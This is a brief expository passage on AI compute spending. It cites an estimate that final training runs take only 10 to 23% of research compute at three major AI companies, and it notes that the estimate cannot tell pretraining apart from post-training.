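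The pattern probably extends beyond Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu (2026) that final training runs account for only 10 to 23% of spending on research and development compute at three major AI companies. The estimate, which is based on financial disclosures, does not separate pretraining from fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether post-training needs as much experimentation at those companies as it did for Olmo 3.
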